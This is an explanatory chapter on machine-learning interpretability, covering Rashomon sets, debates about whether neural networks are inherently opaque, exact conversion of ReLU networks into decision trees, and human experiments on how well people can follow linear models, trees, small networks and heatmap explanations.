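It may seem surprising that three rules or twelve curves can match a model with thousands of weights. One explanation starts from the observation that a finite data set rarely singles out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a family of models as every model *f* in it for which

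*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*<sub>best</sub>) + *θ*,

where *L* is the average loss on the training data and *θ* is a small tolerance. If the loss is the error rate, the best tree makes errors on 14% of the records and *θ* is one point, then every tree with an error rate of up to 15% belongs to the set. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the whole family that belongs to it.

The argument is that a large set of good models probably contains a simple one. If the ratio is *r* and the *k* simple models were a random sample of the family, the chance that none of them is good would be roughly (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With a ratio of 1% and 500 simple models, this is less than 0.7%. Semenova and colleagues make a similar calculation for a family of 100,000 models, with some allowance for chance in the data. They find that 99% confidence that at least one simple model is good requires 526 simple models if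 the ratio is 1%, and 5,156 if it is 0.1%.

They admit that the random sample is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random. Their more realistic version assumes that every complicated model has a simple one close to it, and that the loss changes only gradually between neighbouring models. Under these assumptions, a large enough Rashomon set must include a simple model.

One weakness of the guarantee is that it depends on how models would perform on all future data, which nobody can measure. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest an indirect sign. If several very different methods reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worth the effort. The close scores of the network, the boosted trees and the additive model in the bank's table would be such a sign. Another weakness is that "simple" in these calculations means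 only that a model belongs to a smaller family, so a person might be unable to read any of the 526 simple models.

Some of their evidence comes from experiments. On all 52 data sets they tried, they gradually enlarged the family of models, for example by allowing deeper trees. At first the error of the best model fell, while the fraction of good models grew or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the fraction shrank. They found that this turning point was often a good place to stop, which is close to choosing the smallest model within the margin.

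Noise in the data is another reason to expect simple models to do well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that practitioners should expect this whenever they suspect noise, even if they don't know how much there is. Loan records are a plausible case because repayment depends partly on later illness or unemployment, which no application form records. Even the best model will therefore make many mistakes, and a simpler one may make only slightly more.

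### Equally accurate models that tell different stories

The abundance that makes a readable model likely to exist also means that there may be several, and they can disagree about what matters. The two income rules in the last section did this with straight lines. Additive models have more freedom because their curves can exchange any shape at all. Suppose that for nearly everyone in a bank's records, the length of the credit history *h* equals age *a* minus 20. Then for any function *s*,

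*g*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + *g*<sub>2</sub>(*h*) = [*g*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + *s*(*a* − 20)] + [*g*<sub>2</sub>(*h*) − *s*(*h*)].

Both models give the same predictions for these applicants, but their plots look different. One may show risk falling steeply with age and no effect of credit history, while the other shows a steep effect of credit history and none of age. As with the income rules, the bank can't learn from either model whether age matters in the world.

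Rudin considers this variety an advantage, because an expert can choose the version that makes most sense or add requirements without losing accuracy. She acknowledges that other researchers disagree. An expert who knows that one of the curves must be wrong can use this freedom well, but a bank could just as easily use it to choose the model whose curves look least embarrassing. A sensible precaution is to train several readable models within the margin and rely only on the patterns they share.

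Two models that are each right 85% of the time can disagree on as many as 30% of cases if they make their mistakes on different people. So a readable model that matches the network's accuracy can replace it, but doesn't explain its decisions. An applicant whom the network rejected learns little about why from a readable model that would have approved the loan.

### Tables, images, sound and text

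Most of this evidence concerns tables. Rudin says that the choice of algorithm does affect performance on images and speech, where the inputs are raw pixels or sound recordings, and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. A table's debt column means the same thing in every row, but a pixel may belong to a bird in one photograph and to the sky in the next, so a curve showing that pixel's effect would be useless even if someone could read it. In Rudin's example of classifying birds, the more readable models are themselves neural networks. They compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, and she reports that they are about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which researchers derived them.

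Whether a simpler model works as well on text depends on the task. The records in the New York project included free-text repair tickets. A program can turn such documents into a table by counting words, which may be enough to sort them by topic. For translation or open-ended conversation, linear models and small trees perform far worse than large language models.

On tabular data, a network's strongest competitor may be a tree ensemble. Boosted trees are a common first choice for such data, and Rudin groups them with deep networks among the complex models that often do no better than simple ones. Doohan and colleagues found that networks tended to do better relative to additive models on larger data sets, but this doesn't imply that networks also beat boosted trees. Most of the networks in their review were plain layered ones, and newer designs for tables may do better. An assessor should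 therefore include a well-tuned boosted ensemble in the comparison. If the ensemble is more accurate, the bank has no accuracy-based reason to prefer the network, but the ensemble may still be opaque, because some questions about large tree ensembles are hard to answer even with a program.

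## Comparing when only a neural network can do the task

Nobody has built a readable model that handles translation or open-ended conversation about as well as a large language model, so assessors have no rival to train and measure. They have to ask whether a hypothetical graphical model, decision tree or other learned model that was equally good at language would be easier for people to understand than the network. Most of the debate has taken place in online essays and their comments, so it consists mostly of arguments, with few measurements.

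### The labels on a causal diagram

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) argues that graphical models look readable mainly because people have written names on them. His example is a diagram relating the season, rain, a sprinkler and slippery pavement.

Suppose it is summer, the chance of rain is 20%, and the sprinkler is on half the time, whether or not it rains. The pavement is wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on, so the chance of a wet pavement is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. Someone who sees a wet pavement should put the chance of rain at 0.2/0.6, or about 33%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain falls back to 20%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

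With the names removed, *A* affects *B* and *C*, which both affect *D*, and *D* affects *E*. For one value of *A*, *B* has a 20% chance of being 1 and *C* has a 50% chance, and *D* is 1 if either of them is. The chance that *B* is 1 rises to 33% given that *D* is 1, and falls back to 20% given that *C* is also 1. The arithmetic is the same, but a reader can no longer tell that it concerns the weather. Wentworth points out that the same diagram could show how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity.

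To find out what *B* stands for, a reader would have to record when it is 1 and look for something in the world that happens at the same times. Researchers do the same when they test whether a unit in a neural network responds to trees. Wentworth thinks interpretability is exactly this matching, and concludes that a learned node in a diagram is as hard to interpret as a unit in a network.

A label can also mislead. Suppose a program learns a node from street photographs, and someone names it "rain" because it is usually 1 on rainy days. If the node actually responds to umbrellas, it will also be 1 for a photograph of umbrellas on a sunny beach. A reader who trusts the name won't expect this, whereas a reader with an unlabelled node at least knows to check what it responds to.

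However, the argument applies only to nodes that get their meaning from training. If *B* takes its values from a rain gauge, the name "rain" describes how someone collected the data and is as reliable as the gauge. The same is true of "income" in a decision tree for loans, so the argument has little force against the small trees and additive models that compete with networks on tabular data. It is strong for a model of language, which would need many internal variables that no instrument measures.

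Even without names, a reader can learn some things from the diagram. For example, *A* affects *E* only through *D*, so anyone who knows *D* learns nothing more about *E* from the other three nodes. This is easy to see because there are only five nodes.

### The number of unlabelled parameters

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented under Wentworth's post that its main point is true and important but its title is too strong. Byrnes finds it plausible that a probabilistic model needs far fewer unlabelled parameters than a neural network for the same task. If the probabilistic model needs 5 and the network needs 5,000, he thinks the network is obviously less interpretable. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people can interpret neither model, and calling the network "less interpretable" gives the wrong impression even if it is literally true.

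The network is a thousand times larger in both of these pairs, but the difference matters more when the models are small. Suppose a person needs an hour to work out what one parameter does. Five parameters would take an afternoon, and 5,000 would take two and a half years of full-time work. A trillion would take about 500 million working years, which is already impossible, so it hardly matters that a quadrillion would take a thousand times longer.

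The difference matters again if a program does the work. At a million parameters per second, a program would take twelve days to get through a trillion parameters and about 32 years to get through a quadrillion. The smaller model could be much less opaque to a program, even if a person could not interpret either. These times are optimistic for both models because they assume that each parameter can be understood on its own. *M* for language also remains unknown, because nobody has built the model.

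### Structure that people design

Another commenter accepts that a large unlabelled diagram is hard to read but still considers a network much worse, because whoever builds a graphical model chooses the inference algorithm that produces its answers, whereas training can put almost any computation into a network. Discovering that a network was performing Bayesian inference on an enormous diagram would be major progress, even if researchers couldn't say what a single node meant. People who build such a diagram know from the start that inference is being done on it. Someone replying in the thread partly agrees, but adds that the diagram without its inference algorithm has much the same structure as a network, since both are circuits.

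AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, combines a tree search with a neural network. As *limits to legibility* explains, people can follow the search because it is a sequence of board positions. The network judges how promising a position is, in a way that depends on a huge number of earlier games and is very hard to explain. An observer could therefore follow the search behind a move but not the network's judgements, which are the most important part.

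A researcher who works on probabilistic programming (writing models as programs that include random choices) was more optimistic in the comments on Wentworth's post. The researcher argued that such programs can remain readable because people build them from parts that already mean something. The examples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz, which the researcher considered useful and far more interpretable than learned networks, even if no one person understands all of any one of them. The reply was that a small program for handwritten characters may keep this structure, but a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated. It would have to cover everything from the usual colour of tyres to which inequality to try in a proof, and nobody knows how to name all its parts automatically.

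People wrote Unity and RenderMan, so neither is a learned model. Comparing them with a language model changes both the form of the model and whether a person or a training algorithm supplied the details. Another commenter makes nearly the same objection to Wentworth, that the systems people call interpretable often involve no machine learning at all. The examples do show that people can organise a very large program so that others can read it piece by piece, but not that training could produce such a program for language. The researcher admitted that automatic methods for writing such models were "only in [their] infancy".

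### Whether the difficulty comes from the domain or the network

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) attributes the opacity of models like GPT-4 to the subject matter they have to represent. 1a3orn thinks it obvious that no other kind of machine learning model would be simpler if it predicted human text as well as GPT-4, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. 1a3orn's reason is that people can write about anything that exists or could exist, and a model that predicts their writing has to represent all of it. Researchers have also read or edited parts of some networks, which 1a3orn takes as evidence that the matrices themselves are not the obstacle.

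A proof by Shane Legg gives this some mathematical support. *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) reports his result that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If human text is complex in this sense, no small model can predict it well.

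But a long model need not be opaque. A telephone directory with a million entries can't be made very short, yet anyone can find a number in it because the entries are in alphabetical order. Shuffling them would make the directory almost useless, even though it would contain the same numbers. Legg's theorem implies that a good model of text must be long, but leaves open whether it must be badly organised.

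It is also easy to make a network more opaque without changing its task. Take any network and add a thousand pairs of units. Within each pair, both units have the same incoming weights, and their outgoing weights are equal and opposite, so they always cancel. The new network gives the same output for every input, but a reader has to discover that two thousand of its units do nothing. Since the domain is unchanged, it can't be the source of the extra difficulty. One can write this as

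opacity of the network = lowest opacity of any equally good model + surplus,

where both opacities refer to the same person, question and tools. 1a3orn's position is that the surplus is small for text. The padded network proves that a surplus is possible, but not that ordinary training produces a large one.

Neel Nanda, who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, thinks the networks add difficulties of their own. In a comment on 1a3orn's essay, he agreed that no conventionally interpretable alternative is likely to work, but objected to the suggestion that the domain accounts for all of the difficulty. He pointed to awkward properties of networks such as superposition, in which many features share the same units. 1a3orn conceded that the essay had said too little about concrete difficulties. Their disagreement is about how much of the opacity researchers could remove.

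### Restricting how the model is built

Some people think it is a mistake to train an arbitrary network and try to understand it afterwards. They borrow a rule from software security, which is to restrict how a program is built so that it is easy to check. For example, a programmer can easily write a loop that stops after a hundred rounds, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

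The rule can work for neural networks. Suppose a bank requires every weight in a ReLU network, except the biases, to be zero or positive. Raising an input can then never lower the output, because no unit's output can fall when its inputs rise. An engineer can check this from the signs of the weights, however large the network, without knowing what any unit represents.

One commenter on Wentworth's post argues for restrictions for similar reasons, since more structure leaves less room for dangerous computations and less to inspect. Another supports training separate pieces for jobs that people have defined, instead of optimising the whole system at once, but warns that this may greatly reduce performance. For language, that loss of performance is the main problem. Banks can use the rule about positive weights when they expect more income to mean less risk, but words have no such simple relationship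 to the words that follow them.

In a 2025 comment on Wyeth's post, Byrnes questions whether there was ever a more readable alternative. He asks whether facts such as "tires are usually black" would be in such a system's source code. If they were, the code would be very long, because the world is complicated. If they weren't, the code would have to define an algorithm that learned them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and critics call GPT-3 inscrutable.

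Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He believes that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would change as it learned until it looked like noise. One of his reasons comes from compression. A million digits that repeat "01" can be compressed to the instruction "write 01 half a million times", and once a program has removed every such regularity, what remains has no visible pattern. If learning is a kind of compression, a very good learner's knowledge would look random to anyone without the means to unpack it. Wyeth calls his essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", and trained networks don't reach the ideal compression this argument assumes, since engineers can often round off a network's weights or delete some of them with little loss of accuracy.

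Byrnes is surely right that nobody could write all the facts by hand, but a designer can leave the facts to training and still decide how the model stores them. For example, a bank doesn't know in advance which tests a decision tree will contain, but it knows that each will compare a named column with a number. So the need for learning doesn't by itself rule out a readable format, though we don't have one that works for language.

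### Turning a network into a decision tree

We can convert a neural network with ReLU units into a decision tree that performs exactly as well. A ReLU unit is on when its total input is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a linear formula. The tree can therefore test the units one after another and store the right formula at the end of each branch.

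Take a network with three hidden units that scores loan applications from income *i* and loan size *l*, both in tens of thousands of dollars:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*i* − *l*)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*i* + *l* − 4)

*h*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(2*l* − *i* − 1)

score = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub>

The tree tests in turn whether *i* − *l*, *i* + *l* − 4 and 2*l* − *i* − 1 are above zero. For an applicant with an income of 3 and a loan of 2.5, all three are positive, and the branch ends in the formula 3*i* − 2*l* − 3, which gives a score of 1. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a loan of 1, only *h*<sub>3</sub> is off. The formula is then 2*i* − 4, which gives a score of 4, and a slightly larger loan would not change it.

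Three units with two states each give 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible branches. One of them is never used, because *h*<sub>2</sub> can't be on while the other two are off. If *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub> are both off, neither *i* nor *l* can exceed 1, so their sum can't exceed 4.

With 100 hidden units, the tree could have 2<sup>100</sup> branches, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, though many of these can never occur. If the units form a single layer, geometry limits the number that can occur to 5,051 with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten. Even a tree with 5,051 branches is far too large to read.

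Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed that any network whose activation functions are made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, can be converted exactly into a decision tree. He concluded that neural networks are "interpretable by design" and that the black-box view of them is obsolete. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, proved the result formally for layered ReLU networks. They also described the trees as "white-box", but noted that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a similar theorem for networks with one output unit.

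The theorems are correct, but they don't support Aytekin's conclusion. People can read a small decision tree because it has few branches and each test concerns one meaningful quantity. The converted tree usually has neither advantage. Its tests use weighted sums of many inputs, so working out what "*i* + *l* − 4 is above zero" means in practice is the same problem as interpreting the hidden unit *h*<sub>2</sub>. In a deeper network, the tests for later layers also change from branch to branch, because they depend on which earlier units are on.

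Converting a network into a decision tree can make the model harder to read as a whole. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) studied a type of network in which *M* units can represent a tree with 2<sup>*M*</sup> end points. The network is much shorter because its branches share weights, while the written-out tree repeats them many times.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, keep the tree smaller by building only the branches that training records use. A bank with 2,000 records would get a tree with at most 2,000 end points, although a new applicant might need a branch that hasn't been built. Based on smaller networks, they estimate that their method would convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in roughly 3 to 30 minutes, using between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. An earlier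 method would take about 6 × 10<sup>49</sup> years. They accept that the tree is about as complex as the network and that its interpretability "remains theoretical in nature" unless someone simplifies it.

The tree is more useful for questions about one case. The formula at the end of an applicant's branch gives the exact effect of each input as long as the applicant stays in that branch. But a program can get the same numbers by differentiating the network, without converting it to a tree.

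Monke and colleagues also used pairs of networks and equivalent trees to test BreakDown, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. Each pair computes the same function, so the estimates should agree. When the task was to predict a number, the estimates usually differed by less than 5%. On three classification tasks, they differed by more than 200% of the typical contribution, perhaps partly because the typical contribution was close to zero. An assessor relying on these estimates could conclude that two models work differently even though they give the same output for every input.

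Large language models are harder to convert into decision trees. Their attention layers multiply activations by each other, and Villani and McBurney found that layers with such products break down into formulas more complicated than linear ones. Many language models also use smooth activation functions, which a tree can only approximate, and a closer approximation needs more branches. Conversion therefore doesn't provide a practical alternative to neural networks for language tasks. Where conversion does work, it shows that being a decision tree is not enough to make a model readable.

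### Evidence that could decide the dispute

A fair experiment would need a task that two kinds of learned model can do equally well and that requires internal variables nobody measures. Predicting the next word in very simple stories might be suitable, if someone could train a graphical model to do it as well as a small neural network. The assessor would remove the labels from both models, give each model to one of two comparable groups of people with the same questions, tools and time, and check their answers on new stories. If the domain causes the difficulty, as 1a3orn believes, the two groups should do about equally well. If the network's structure adds much to the difficulty, as Nanda believes, the group with the network should do worse. Restoring the labels for some participants would show how much the labels help and whether they mislead anyone.

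Repeating the experiment with larger models would test Byrnes's reply. He would expect a clear gap between a model with a few parameters and a network with thousands, but little practical difference once both were enormous. The assessor should include automated tools in some trials, because a gap that disappears for people may persist for a program.

Researchers can learn something about the surplus without a rival model. They can train a network on a one-line rule, such as 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 4, and ask people to recover the rule from the weights. If people fail, the domain can't be the cause. Researchers can also train two networks on the same text, one normally and one under restrictions meant to make its parts readable. If the restricted network predicts equally well and people answer more questions about it correctly, at least some of the ordinary network's opacity was avoidable.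 If it predicts worse, the result is ambiguous, because the restriction may have removed something the task requires or may have been the wrong one.

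## Testing whether people can follow the model

To find out whether its loan officers will find fifteen tests easier to use than twelve curves, a bank has to show people each model, ask them questions about it and check the answers. Counting a model's weights or nodes, as Billa and colleagues did, doesn't measure how easy the model is to use.

### Designing the test

The task should match the question the claim addresses, because people can do well on one task and badly on another. In a simulation task, participants receive the model and a set of inputs and work out the output, as in Lipton's definition of simulatability. A loan officer who has to check decisions by hand needs this ability. A rejected applicant is more likely to wonder whether a higher income would have helped, so the assessor changes one input and asks participants for the new output. An auditor wants to catch mistakes,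 so the assessor includes cases where the model is badly wrong and records whether participants notice.

The participants should resemble the person named in the claim. People recruited online can stand in for loan applicants, but probably not for engineers.

The assessor also has to decide how to show the model. The same decision tree is easier to follow as a diagram than as a page of code, so the results depend on both the model and its presentation. An assessor who compares a tree drawn as a diagram with a network printed as a list of numbers will learn little about the models themselves.

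Participants can also get answers right by guessing. The rule 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 4 gives "yes" for eight of its sixteen inputs, so a participant who tosses a coin is right half the time. But if the assessor changes *b* and asks for the new output, the answer stays the same in 12 of 16 cases. A participant who always repeats the earlier answer would score 75% without looking at the model. The assessor can prevent this by picking cases so that the answer changes in half of them.

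Even with balanced cases, the raw scores look better than they are. If a share *k* of the participants work out the answer and the rest toss a coin, the share of correct answers is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

A score of 60% therefore means that only about 20% of participants worked out the answer, assuming that nobody made a systematic mistake.

Several other controls are useful:

- The models should be about equally accurate, for the reasons that apply to any comparison of rivals.
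- Participants who know that debt makes default more likely can often guess a loan model's output without reading it. The assessor can give the inputs meaningless names, or include a group that answers without seeing the model.
- Participants get tired and learn as they go, so the order of the models should vary at random.
- The assessor should write down the hypotheses before collecting any data.

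The number of participants also matters. With 50 people per model and one question each, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 10 percentage points. A gap of 15 points could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Trees, logistic regression and small networks

Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues ran such a test with 1,000 people recruited online and reported it in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). Slack, Friedler and colleagues described the same study more briefly in a workshop paper with the same title. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. A logistic regression is a linear model that uses an S-shaped curve to convert its weighted sum into a probability.

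The researchers trained the models on artificial data so that nobody could use outside knowledge. They generated 10,000 points with two, four or eight input variables and labelled each point by whether one chosen coordinate was negative. They then rotated the points so that the label depended on all the variables, but left one extra two-variable data set unrotated. Every model was right on at least 99% of held-out points, so the comparison was fair in terms of accuracy.

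Participants received the decision tree as a diagram. For the logistic regression, they used a worksheet to multiply each input by its weight, add the results and convert the total into a probability. The network's worksheet repeated these steps for every unit, with one page per layer. The paper describes a network with one hidden layer of three units, but its example worksheet has two hidden layers of three units each.

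After working out one output, participants had to give the output for a slightly different input. They could see their earlier calculations, but the worksheet didn't lead them through the steps again. Half of all the correct answers were "yes", and half of the changes altered the answer. The analysis covers the 930 people who said they had done their best and who passed a simple addition question. As percentages, the results are:

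| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

The number of people who got both answers right was 594 for the tree, 425 for the logistic regression and 337 for the network. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time.

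The tree was clearly the easiest to follow, but the gap between the logistic regression and the network is less certain on the original input. Friedler and colleagues considered 28 statistical tests and multiplied each p-value by 28, because one test in twenty will look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for this gap was 0.046, which would have counted as significant if this were the only test, but the corrected value was 1.3.

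When the input changed, people did worst with the network, and their score of 53.7% was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Of the people who had worked out the network's original output correctly, 61% were also right about the changed input, compared with 72% for the logistic regression and 83% for the tree. Repeating a correct first answer would have been right about half the time. Many people could therefore carry out the network's calculation without learning much about how its output depends on its inputs.

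These results support the common belief that networks are harder to follow, at least for very small models in these presentations. But the scores for the logistic regression are surprisingly low. After correction for guessing, about 27% of participants worked out its original output, which required adding between two and eight products, compared with 54% for the tree and 20% for the network. Most participants couldn't use the logistic regression even with a worksheet, so it was hardly transparent to them, even if it was more transparent than the network.

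The worksheets probably account for part of this. They tested whether people could do a series of multiplications without a mistake, and they included an unnecessary step, calculating the probability. The probability is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is zero or more, so anyone who knew this could have read the answer from the sign of the total.

People did better with the trees than with linear models, even though the rotated data suited linear models. After the rotation, a slanted line separated "yes" from "no". A linear model can represent that line directly, but a tree that tests one variable at a time has to approximate it with many small steps. One tree with only two input variables had a path of ten tests.

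### Counting the operations

Friedler and colleagues wanted a measure that would predict how hard a model is to follow without a new experiment each time. They proposed the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. At each test in a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached an end point and decides which branch to take. That makes three operations per test, and their two published examples each include two more at the end of the path. A path with *t* tests therefore takes

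3*t* + 2

operations, which gives 17 for a path of five tests and 32 for a path of ten.

We can apply the measure to the four-input rule. The shortest path through its tree has two tests and the longest has four. For the other two forms, we count one operation for each multiplication, addition, comparison and input lookup. The linear rule has four multiplications (two of them by 1), three additions and a comparison. The one-unit network also has an addition for its constant and a second comparison inside the ReLU.

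| Form of the rule | Operations | Operations without look-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, shortest path | 8 | 5 |
| Tree, longest path | 14 | 9 |
| Linear rule | 12 | 8 |
| One-unit network | 14 | 10 |

The tree needs about 10 operations on average over all sixteen inputs, fewer than either of the other forms. But if someone counts look-ups for the tree and not for the linear rule, the linear rule needs only 8 and comes out ahead of the tree, so an assessor has to use the same counting rule for every model.

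The measure also treats all operations as equally hard. Comparing 34 with 50 takes a person a moment, but multiplying −218 by 0.37 takes much longer and is more likely to go wrong. This may be one reason people did better with the trees.

In the experiment, people took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy clearly fell for decision trees, but showed no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks. Friedler and colleagues suggest that the operation counts for those two models covered too narrow a range to reveal a trend, or that operation count matters less for them.

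A more serious problem is that the operation counts for logistic regression and networks did not overlap. Even the largest logistic regression, with eight inputs, needs only 8 multiplications. The network on the printed worksheet has two inputs and needs 18, with 6 in the first layer, 9 in the second and 3 in the output. The experiment therefore can't show whether people did worse with the network because of something about networks or because the worksheet was longer.

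A better comparison would match the workload. For example, an assessor could give one group a logistic regression with 18 inputs and another group the two-input network, so that both groups do 18 multiplications. If the groups scored equally, the length of the calculation would probably explain the original gap. If the network group still scored lower, the way the network combines its steps would have to explain the difference.

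Operation count is only one candidate for such a measure. Friedler and colleagues mention an earlier study by Lage and others, who used human experiments to choose among several simple measures of readability. The chosen measure differed between data sets, so an assessor who uses one measure for every task may rank the models wrongly on some of them.

### Larger models

We can't infer from the experiment how people would compare models of the size that banks and hospitals use. We already know that people can't work through a network with 20,000 weights or an ensemble of 400 deep trees by hand.

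A useful test of larger models would have to let participants use software. One group might get the bank's network and a screen where they can change inputs and see the new output. Another group might get the same screen for an additive model, along with its twelve curves. Both groups would then say which of several changes would reverse a rejection, or pick out the decisions that look like errors. If the groups did equally well, the curves would not have helped with those questions, even though the additive model is far easier to simulate.

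### Experts and the weights of a logistic regression

Most participants in the online experiment were presumably not specialists, and experts might do better. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested AI researchers and practitioners at JP Morgan on logistic regressions with only two inputs. They invited 101 people and analysed the answers of 36.

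The difficulty they studied comes from the S-shaped curve, which makes a weight multiply the odds rather than add a fixed amount to the output. The odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With a weight of 1.61, raising the input by 1 multiplies the odds by about 5. If Alice has a 10% risk of default, her odds rise from 0.111 to 0.556, which is a risk of 36%, an increase of 26 points. Bob starts at 25%, and the same change in the input raises his risk by 38 points, to 63%.

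The researchers also made a version with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1 instead of the curve. In this version, the weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, which adds 31 percentage points to both risks. They showed participants the weights of both versions, gave them a starting input and its output, and asked how the output would change when one input changed.

Participants were fairly good at predicting the direction of the change for both versions. When they were asked to predict its size, most answers were correct for the straight-line version. For the logistic version, the most common response was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and few answers were correct. The estimated difference in success rates was between 23 and 50 percentage points.

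This shows that experts can fail to answer a basic question about one of the simplest models in use. However, Dervovic and colleagues didn't tell participants what kind of models they were looking at. Participants had to guess the role of the weights from three practice examples, which is easier for a straight line than for a curve. An expert who knew the model was a logistic regression could have looked up the formula and calculated the answer. The result is best read as evidence about people who receive little more than a list of weights.

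On credit and bankruptcy data sets, the straight-line version ranked cases by risk almost as well as the original, but it turns risks below about 7% into 0 and risks above about 93% into 1. A bank that has to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk couldn't use it.

### Whether a readable model leads to better decisions

People who can simulate a model may still use it poorly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this, with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated New York City apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

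Some participants saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Participants saw either the model's weights or a black box. The two models gave identical rounded predictions for the apartments in the main comparison, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. In the first experiment, another group had no model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-variable model guessed its predictions best, which agrees with the usual view of small linear models. But in their final estimates, they followed that model no more closely than other participants followed the eight-variable black box. Participants would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted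 the model's predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with the black box did, even though the weight explained the error.

A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. In the third, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that displaying the weights had distracted people from the unusual apartment, and that making their own estimate first had forced them to look at it.

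They tested this in a fourth experiment by telling some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without this message, people who saw the model's weights again corrected it less than people who saw a black box, but with the message the difference was not significant. This fits the idea that the extra numbers overloaded people, though it doesn't directly show what they had been paying attention to.

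Showing the weights therefore did harm in three of the four experiments, but the harm depended on the procedure, and a short warning removed it. These results don't show that black boxes are better for catching errors in general. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they had found the unusual apartments themselves by reading the weights and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. They had time to study the whole formula, while their participants had to price one apartment after another. Readable weights may help an auditor more than they help someone who makes quick decisions.

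The amount of information also mattered. In the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight weights was the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed them least on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the results of their planned tests. Still, it suggests that a linear model with as few as eight input variables can lose the benefit of being readable.

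### When people see an explanation instead of the model

People who use a large network often receive a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. A common kind is a heatmap highlighting the parts of an input that most affected the output. A test that uses such an explanation measures the explanation as well as the network, so participants may do badly because the explanation is wrong.

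In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much wrong explanations matter. They showed 200 people wavy curves that an AI system had supposedly sorted into class A or class B. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size occurred at random, so participants needed the explanation, a heatmap, to know where to look.

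The researchers wrote the rule themselves instead of using a real AI system, so they could control exactly how accurate the heatmap was. For one group it covered all of the right stretch, and for the others they shifted it to cover 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap of the heatmap with the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions |
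|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

More accurate explanations helped, but not in proportion to their accuracy. Raising accuracy from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, since people in both groups were close to guessing. The study was too small to show whether going from 85% to 100% helps. Researchers therefore can't assume that improving an explanation method's fidelity by a few points will help anyone understand the model better.

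Many people also struggled when the explanations were perfect. Of the 51 people who saw completely accurate heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others did little better than chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly. The heatmaps showed people where to look, but they had to discover what to look for from the feedback.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Experts can make the opposite error. In the JP Morgan experiment, most participants said neither version of the model was easier to use, although they did much better with the straight-line version. An assessor who only asks people whether they find a model clear could therefore be wrong in either direction.

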